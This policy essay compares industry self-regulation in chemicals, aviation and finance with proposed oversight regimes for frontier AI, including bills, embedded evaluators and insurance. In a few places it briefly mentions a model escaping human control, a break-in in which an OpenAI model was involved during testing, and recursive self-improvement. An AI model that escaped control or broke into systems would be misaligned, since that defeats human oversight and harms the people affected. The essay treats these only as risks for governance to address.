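A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to take part.

The program required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't set an amount. A company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets and sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but hadn't done so by 2000.

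That year King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation without penalties worked. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

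Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to the program, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left the program, so this comparison had little data to draw on. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

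Dirty companies may have joined because they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make the program appear to cause problems they already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Their earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Any link between such pressure and the Louisiana plant's pollution should therefore come from the program.

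They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The earlier version, with a smaller sample, found increases of 7–9% in the pollution intensity of air emissions, and only in some of its tests, so the exact size is uncertain. None of these studies found that the average member cut pollution because of the program. King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded companies from pressure to do more, because they could point to an industry code.

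The same program seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%, though another method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The program probably worked for accidents and not for routine emissions because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and appears on the news, while emissions mostly harm the neighbors and appear in a database. If so, self-regulation reduced only the harms that companies had their own reasons to prevent.

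The association has since made outside audits compulsory. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the reforms seemed to have helped. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no detectable effect on emissions. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste without confirming that the plan is any good. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it doesn't compare them with non-members, a comparison that had earlier made the program look bad.

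### Aircraft

The US government writes the safety rules for airliners. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers, because it can't match the industry's expertise or salaries. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this, with reason, as a good example of sharing experts. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, so the risk per flight fell about thirtyfold.

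Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. An investigation by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee found in September 2020 that Boeing had been under pressure to keep up with Airbus, and that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.

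Those employees answered to both the FAA and Boeing, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited in the House report, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA also failed when it had the information. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying until after the second crash.

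The planes stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. The risk of such losses should have made Boeing careful, but managers often care less about a distant, uncertain loss than about next month's deadline. Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who represents it at manufacturers and by creating penalties for managers who interfere with those representatives.

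The US Navy deals with a similar problem by dividing authority among its own people. It lost about one submarine every three years to accidents and other noncombat causes between 1915 and 1963, when the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Since then, the officials who manage a submarine's cost and schedule have had to choose from designs that a separate technical authority approves, while a third group enforces the safety rules. By 2011, the Navy hadn't lost any submarines certified under this system. An organization can therefore check itself reasonably well if the people who check, unlike Boeing's representatives, don't answer to the people with the deadline.

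### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under government supervision. FINRA was formed in 2007, when two older industry regulators merged, and oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and 600,000 brokers. Its members fund it through fees. People from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

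FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so an expelled firm has to leave the business. The chemical association could only have taken away a company's right to use a logo. Because FINRA has so much power, courts want the government to supervise it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

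The best evidence on conduct in the industry comes from a 2019 study by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, who used the disciplinary records that FINRA makes public. About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. FINRA makes misconduct unusually visible but leaves many repeat offenders in place. As with INPO, nobody knows how brokers would behave without FINRA. A purely public regulator might do no better, since the SEC and FINRA both failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008.

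In finance, the SEC began a voluntary supervision program in 2004 that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices, and the SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

### Frontier AI under the same conditions

Self-regulation has worked better when outsiders could see what companies did, there was an agreed way to measure it, companies were penalized for bad conduct, a government backed the industry's own inspectors, and one company's accident hurt the others. Four cases can't prove that all of these conditions are necessary, but frontier AI does poorly on most of them.

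King and Lenox argue that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. They could study chemical companies only because the law required factories to report their emissions. AI developers publish test results, but they choose most of the tests, and much of the risk comes from models that only their staff can use. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim, not from OpenAI. Embedded evaluators should make developers' conduct more visible. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and its record suggests that the public needn't see everything as long as someone with power does. An evaluator who could report only to the developer would be a much weaker check.

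Safety is harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors can count how often a reactor shuts down automatically in 7,000 hours of operation. AI developers don't agree on what to compare a model with when they assess whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. INPO also relies heavily on judgment and avoids checklists, but its inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. An AI version of INPO could start with things that are easier to grade, such as how quickly staff respond to an alarm or whether they monitor internal tests. This would measure how carefully a company works, which is useful but doesn't establish that its model is safe.

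Who agrees on the measures also matters. The American Petroleum Institute writes technical standards for oil companies and also lobbies for them. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that its safety standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could meet. The government had turned many of these standards into regulations, so the regulations were weak too. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. California's SB 53 carries a similar risk because developers choose their own thresholds, as companies chose their own targets under Responsible Care.

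No AI developer currently risks expulsion from anything it needs. SB 53's fines are trivial for a company with billions in revenue, though the EU's fines and its power to keep a model off the market are more serious. Insurance could add pressure, as it does for nuclear reactors. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the major developers, to cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks this is unlikely unless governments require the insurance. An insurer would also struggle to set premiums because there is no history of AI catastrophes to learn from.

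Government oversight is much weaker in AI than in nuclear power. When INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, the NRC had about 4,000 and $1 billion. The US center that tests frontier models has a budget about 1% the size of the NRC's at that time, and it can't stop a release. An industry institute for AI might easily become larger than the agency meant to supervise it. Bhardwaj, who wants AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's peer inspections, agrees that private coordination works only within a system of public authority. Several AI leaders have proposed industry bodies, including one modeled on FINRA, but FINRA's power to expel depends on a federal law that makes membership compulsory.

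AI comes closest to meeting the condition that a disaster at one company would threaten the whole industry. But Taylor and Wolak point out that this shared exposure didn't restrain the banks, because governments regarded them as essential and rescued them. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, had to take seriously the threat that an accident would end their industry, because a country can replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity. If politicians come to see AI as essential to the economy or to competition with China, developers will have less reason to fear for the industry's survival.

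Even companies that share a reputation can protect it without making anything safer. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, whereas chemical companies that pollute suffer mainly if the public thinks badly of them, and a trade association can try to improve public opinion. AI developers could likewise respond to an accident with a joint advertising campaign.

### Where the comparison fails

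Frontier AI has far fewer companies than any of these industries. INPO had 26 member utilities in 2011, and the chemical association had about 180 companies. A handful of developers can reach agreement more easily, and misconduct by any one of them is easier to notice. But American utilities mostly served separate regions at government-regulated prices, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without learning how to take its customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see the secrets that OpenAI would most like to have. The official in charge of offshore drilling raised the same worry about creating a version of INPO for the oil industry. Inspectors from outside the industry would reduce this problem, though they would know less about the technology.

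AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors. INPO visits a plant every two years, and the reactor has usually changed little since the last visit. An AI developer may release several models in that time, each with abilities that the previous inspection didn't cover. Inspectors would have to be present almost continuously or concentrate on the company's habits, which change more slowly than its models.

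A national club can't cover every developer that matters. Every American reactor has a known site and an NRC license, but an AI developer in another country can train a model without joining the club, and a developer that releases its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall them. If downloadable models stay only months behind the leaders, a club of leading companies could delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if others used it to prepare defenses. Strict rules for members might also drive customers to less careful companies outside the club. INPO didn't face this danger because every nuclear utility belonged.

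The most troubling difference is that most of these safety systems followed a disaster. The utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, the chemical companies responded to Bhopal, the Navy acted within 54 days of losing the *Thresher*, and Congress reformed aircraft certification after 346 people had died. Each industry survived to learn from what happened. A pandemic started with an AI model's help might kill far more people than all these disasters combined, and a model that escaped human control might leave nobody able to write better rules.

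Developers would therefore have to learn mostly from near misses. INPO circulates lessons from its inspections with the plant's name removed, so that a utility can admit a mistake without giving its critics something to use against it. There are so few frontier developers that their engineers could often guess which company had made a mistake, even with its name removed.

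## Ways to divide standard-setting between developers, auditors and governments

The American proposals of 2026 differ most on who can stop a developer from releasing a model when people disagree about how dangerous it is. A hypothetical case helps to compare them.

A developer plans to launch a model in two weeks. In its safety framework, it promised to hold back any model that more than doubles beginners' success rate at a difficult step in making a pathogen. In the company's own test, 11 of 20 beginners succeed with the model's help and 5 of 20 succeed without it, so the success rate is 2.2 times as high with the model. Managers then discover that three of the 11 had studied biology. Without those three, the figures are 8 of 17 and 5 of 20, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. The managers say the model is within the limit. The company's biologists say the groups are too small to settle the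 question and ask for a larger test, which would take six weeks.

California's SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, but the managers can plausibly argue that they are following it. If they launched, the Attorney General would struggle to prove that they had violated it.

The table shows how the main designs would divide the work. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI are proposals in Congress, and none is law.

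| Design | Writes and revises the standard | Tests models | Certifies the result | Can stop a release | Covers firms that don't volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company | The company, with a hired auditor checking its controls | Nobody | The company | No |
| Hassabis's industry body | The body, under government supervision | The body | The body | The company at first, later the body | Only if a law requires membership |
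| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers and a federal center | The federal center | Nobody | The company | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers | Developers and registered evaluators | Nobody | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Yes |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | The government | The agency, or private testers it authorizes | The agency or those testers | The government | Yes |
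| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Licensed private verifiers | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Department, in an emergency | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce Department | Private verifiers | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Department | Government evaluators | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Insurers' inspectors | Insurers, by agreeing to provide cover | The government, if a developer has no cover | Yes |

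Developers would pay the auditors under the Accord and the verifiers under FRONTIER. The industry would fund Hassabis's body, and taxpayers would presumably pay for the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI) on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each promised four layers of control: the company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and much of how it is tested.

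The White House announced dates on 3 December, but no law requires the companies to meet them. According to Reuters, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the internal controls. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

In the invented case, the internal team would probably learn of the disputed test. The auditor might not, because under the Accord it assesses whether the company's controls work and doesn't have to approve each model. If the managers insisted on launching, the board committee could overrule them, since its role under the Accord includes making sure that the company fixes any problems. But the committee's members are company directors, and the company wants the revenue. Nobody would have to tell the government or the public about the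 dispute.

Officials might already have the model under an executive order of 2 June, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, and the final order rules out any licensing requirement. The public wouldn't learn how officials judged the model. In a letter of 9 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition complained that the framework for these reviews is itself confidential.

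Officials have more power than the order gives them. In June, they forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, and a developer that remembers this might delay a launch if officials object. The threat of suspension is effective, but companies can't plan around it, and nobody can check whether officials apply it fairly.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to keep a dispute private. Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff, under terms it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

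OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If the developer in the example had adopted Anthropic's terms, METR's staff could probably read the test records and hear the biologists' side of the argument. They couldn't stop the launch, though they could write a critical report. Analyzing the evidence, drafting the report and agreeing on redactions might easily take more than two weeks. Under OpenAI's terms, the agreed scope would also matter. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, might have no reason to see a trial with human volunteers. Even a short delay in publication would let the company launch first.

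Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, because an examiner works for an agency that can restrict or close the bank, whereas METR has only its reputation and its right to publish. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change a company's behavior without other tools, including a way to tell outsiders about a failed safety check and a duty to fix what the check found. A right to call a regulator on the day of the disagreement would probably help more in this case than wider access to the company's files.

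Payment can also affect how freely an evaluator speaks. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but Goodfire is a business, so readers of its reports should want to know whether OpenAI is also a customer. Access can have the same effect, because evaluators need the newest models to do their best research, and a developer can decline to invite them back.

### An industry body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the industry fund a standards body under government oversight, modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The Next Web reported that it would begin with voluntary reviews, and several competitors praised the plan. By mid-September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. These companies and three others then committed in the Accord to meet regularly about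 standards, but they did not create an institution with its own testers.

Unlike the developer's own staff, an industry body's testers could rerun a disputed trial without having promised a launch date. But while reviews are voluntary, the developer could withdraw the model from review and release it anyway. Without a law requiring developers to join, like the one that requires brokers to join FINRA, the body could do little about a member that refused.

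Its funders would also have mixed motives. They might be strict because they gain when a rival has to delay a model, or lenient because their own models will face the same test next. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so government supervision would protect the members as well as the public.

### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create a market of private firms that check AI developers, and the government would supervise those firms. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, that version places more duties on larger companies. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it. A developer with revenue above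 $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. An ordinary auditor would have to accept the hypothetical company's limit and check only whether the model had more than doubled beginners' success. A verifier could object that doubling is too much, or that a test with 20 people in each group is too small to rely on. It would also consider models that only the company's staff use.

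The verifier would probably learn of the dispute, but it couldn't stop the launch. The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict work that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk with much the same figures for deaths and damage as SB 53. An ambiguous result about one step toward a pathogen probably wouldn't count as an imminent risk, so the company could launch.

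ARI has criticized the bill for leaving the release of seriously dangerous models up to developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has advocated independent verification, supports the bill but also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. The bill probably does have this weakness, since both a critic and a supporter point to it.

Fathom argues for a market because competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law, and because the government can revoke the license of any verifier whose work proves poor. The small number of customers is a weakness in this plan. If five developers met the spending and revenue thresholds, a verifier that upset one of them would risk losing one of its five possible customers. The July text includes rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government study of the market, which would help, but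 a verifier usually loses its license only after something has gone wrong.

Amuse on X, a commentator's newsletter, raises the opposite concern, that a few approved firms with long waiting lists could keep new developers out of the market. This objection is weaker against FRONTIER, which wouldn't generally require approval before release, than against MONITOR, which would require it and rely on private verifiers.

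The original bill would also have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI objected that this ban would take effect immediately, while the market in verifiers would take years to develop. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that lets more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That removes much of ARI's objection. OpenAI backed the bill in September, before the revision.

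### A government test without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require developers to submit their most capable models to a federal center before release. The center would have no veto, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in a critique that the requirement is therefore only as strong as the center's capacity to meet its deadlines.

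The federal center would probably see the disputed test and might want the extra six weeks. The developer could wait for the deadline to pass, explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable, and launch. It might face lawsuits if the model later caused severe harm, but Khan notes that the blueprint states liability as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable rule.

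Khan's most serious criticism is that Congress could override working state laws as soon as it passed the federal framework, possibly years before the federal tests were ready. There are no accepted ways to measure two of the dangers the framework is meant to address, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Khan also doubts that the term "severe risk" can work without a definition. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report under it.

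Congress could fix the timing by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests work. A deeper flaw is that the annual audits would check only whether a developer follows its own framework. Khan also suggests that regulators receive a confidential, unredacted copy of each company's report, since otherwise the company would largely decide what others can know. With only about five frontier developers, Khan adds, the government might find it quicker to do the assessments itself than to build a private industry to do them.

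A similar deadline appears in the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. Developers would have to share information about their safety tests and generally follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the NSA failed to finish in time, developers could release the model anyway.

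This bill would handle the invented case fairly well. If the review began 30 days before the planned launch and the awkward result came 16 days later, the agency could extend the review, leaving 44 days, just enough for the six-week test. But a larger trial or a slow start would use up the margin.

Any deadline for the government needs a rule for what happens if the government misses it. If the model can then go on sale, a slow agency puts the public at risk, and the developer has a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly. If the sale has to wait, the delay hurts the developer and its customers, and the agency has less reason to hurry. Congress could at least keep developers from profiting by their own delays by pausing the deadline whenever they owe the agency an answer.

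### A government that can block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need testing before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified third party test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favoritism. The testers could work for a federal agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

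Amodei says Anthropic at first favored only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the important ones. By June 2026, he considered the dangers clear enough for binding rules. Under this design, the hypothetical company would have to satisfy the government's testers, and the government could block the model's release if it failed to do so.

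The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October would give the government a much weaker power. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting any federal standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A judge deciding whether to block a model would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

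Nathan Calvin objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. The government's lawyers would surely raise that harm, but the wording still favors the developer. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security, containment failures and automated research.

The draft would probably fail in the invented case because of its timing. An evaluator that finds an imminent danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA. If the evaluator waits for the six-week trial, the 72 hours won't begin until a month after the launch. If it reports sooner, the department has to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties using a test that the company's staff can't agree about.

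In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. The last two address the speed of progress, which tests of individual models can't. Ten models in a row might each pass their tests while AI advanced too quickly for governments and companies to prepare for its effects.

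Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would set up a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. Schiff argues that competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

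Approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. The invented company would have to show the regulator that its model was safe enough, and an inconclusive trial would hurt its case. Under FRONTIER or Anthropic's draft, the same trial would help the company, because the government would have to show that the danger was imminent. When evidence is this thin, the burden of proof may matter more than who runs the test. Putting the burden on developers does mean that the regulator will sometimes delay harmless models, including ones that could help people.

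The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before the company's own staff could use them and before release. The earlier test would matter in the invented case, because under a law that covered only public releases, the company could use the model for its own research during the six weeks. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

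Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three proposals, partly because it is the only one that deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But SAFE AI would concentrate nearly every power in one department. The courts might be the only check on a mistaken or politically motivated Commerce Secretary, and the events of June suggest that developers have reason to worry about this.

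### Insurance as regulation

Insurers can act as private regulators because they can refuse to cover careless customers or charge them more. Suppose a developer with $20 billion to lose has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. It can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year, and a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $10 million a year to it. If the law makes the company buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium is about $100 million a year. The same safeguard would cut the premium by about $50 million.

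This works only if the developer is legally liable for the damage, since otherwise there is nothing to insure. The insurer must also be able to tell whether a safeguard reduces the risk. If it charges careful and careless developers the same, insurance can increase the risk, because somebody else pays for the developer's mistakes. The insurer needs enough of its own money at stake to take inspections seriously, and developers mustn't be able to go without cover or switch to a less strict insurer. Trout's proposed mutual insurer is meant to meet these conditions.

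Frontier AI doesn't meet most of them yet. The SAFE AI Act would help with liability. Even an insurer that can't yet price the risk could demand precautions, such as live monitoring of every internal test. The invented company's policy might require it to report any result near its danger threshold, and the insurer could then threaten to cancel the policy unless the company waited for the larger trial. The company could refuse and launch uninsured, unless the law required insurance before release.

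Insurance also works better for a $5 billion cyberattack than for a pandemic that kills millions. The insurer would run out of money long before it paid for the pandemic, so it too would have little reason to care about the worst part of the risk.

### Developers outside the system

The companies that most need a voluntary arrangement are the least likely to join it. The Accord binds only its six signatories, which don't include large American developers such as Amazon and Microsoft. The congressional bills would cover companies whether or not they volunteered, but a threshold can leave gaps. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer needed a licensed verifier only if it met both the spending and the revenue thresholds. A new company could therefore spend $20 billion on its first model and avoid the requirement because it had almost no revenue.

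Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. The break-in began in a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it, and it wouldn't cover the invented case either.

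American law can keep foreign developers' products out of the American market, but otherwise it has limited reach over them. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would use access to AI models and markets as leverage to get companies and countries to join. This could work on a developer that wants American customers or depends on American models, but it would have much less effect on one that has its own chips and a large market at home.

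Elon Musk wants developers to test one another's models and would include three or four leading Chinese companies. That would reach further than any American bill, if the Chinese companies agreed. But each company would have to show an unreleased model to its rivals, who in the invented case would also learn which dangerous ability the model might have.

### Prospects in Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the AI industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans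 in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

SAFE AI had one Republican backer in early December, and the other two main proposals had none. Obernolte, who introduced FRONTIER with Trahan, hadn't formally joined the revised version. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends will need reintroducing in January.

The administration may also act. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of early October, or by around the beginning of February. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

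Even if Congress passed SAFE AI quickly, most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. The exception is that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If the law passed in March 2027, government evaluators might not be in place until September 2028. Until then, the developer in the invented case would mostly be deciding for itself, unless the Commerce Secretary used the emergency powers.

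## The argument that safety work depends on raising capital

The main bills in Congress all rest on the assumption that private companies will keep paying for frontier models. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have long justified their fundraising as a way to make AI safer. That justification holds only if important safety work requires frontier models, frontier models require vast amounts of capital, and enough of that capital goes to safety work.

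### From donations to the stock market

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. According to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), the laboratory received $137 million in cash and at least $100 million in cloud credits and discounts. Its researchers at first thought that progress would depend more on good ideas than on supercomputers.

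In March 2019, OpenAI changed course and announced a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The company said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits everyone, mainly by trying to build a safe version, but it didn't argue that safety research in particular required the money.

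OpenAI planned to concentrate on research and work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. That plan lasted about a year. By 2020 the company had to show that it could earn revenue before it could raise more money, so it built its first product. OpenAI says this taught it how much safety in real use differs from what it had expected in the lab. That is a benefit, but to raise more money the company had changed the plan that its earlier funding was meant to support.

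In 2019 OpenAI guessed that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In December 2024 it said that it again needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship program, a speaker from OpenAI said it would in a sense be preferable for OpenAI to be just a nonprofit, and gave the cost of data centers as the reason it isn't.

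Anthropic tied raising capital to safety research much more directly. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it wrote that it existed largely because safety researchers had to work on frontier systems, which required an organization that could handle large models and also put safety first. It conceded that this forced a difficult trade-off, because research meant to make AI safer could speed up the release of dangerous systems, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

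In July 2025 Amodei applied the same reasoning to investment from Gulf states. In a memo to staff that Wired obtained, he said Anthropic would seek their money. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without their capital. By September Anthropic had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). This reasoning has no obvious limit, because if safety depends on being at the frontier, that can justify taking money from almost anyone.

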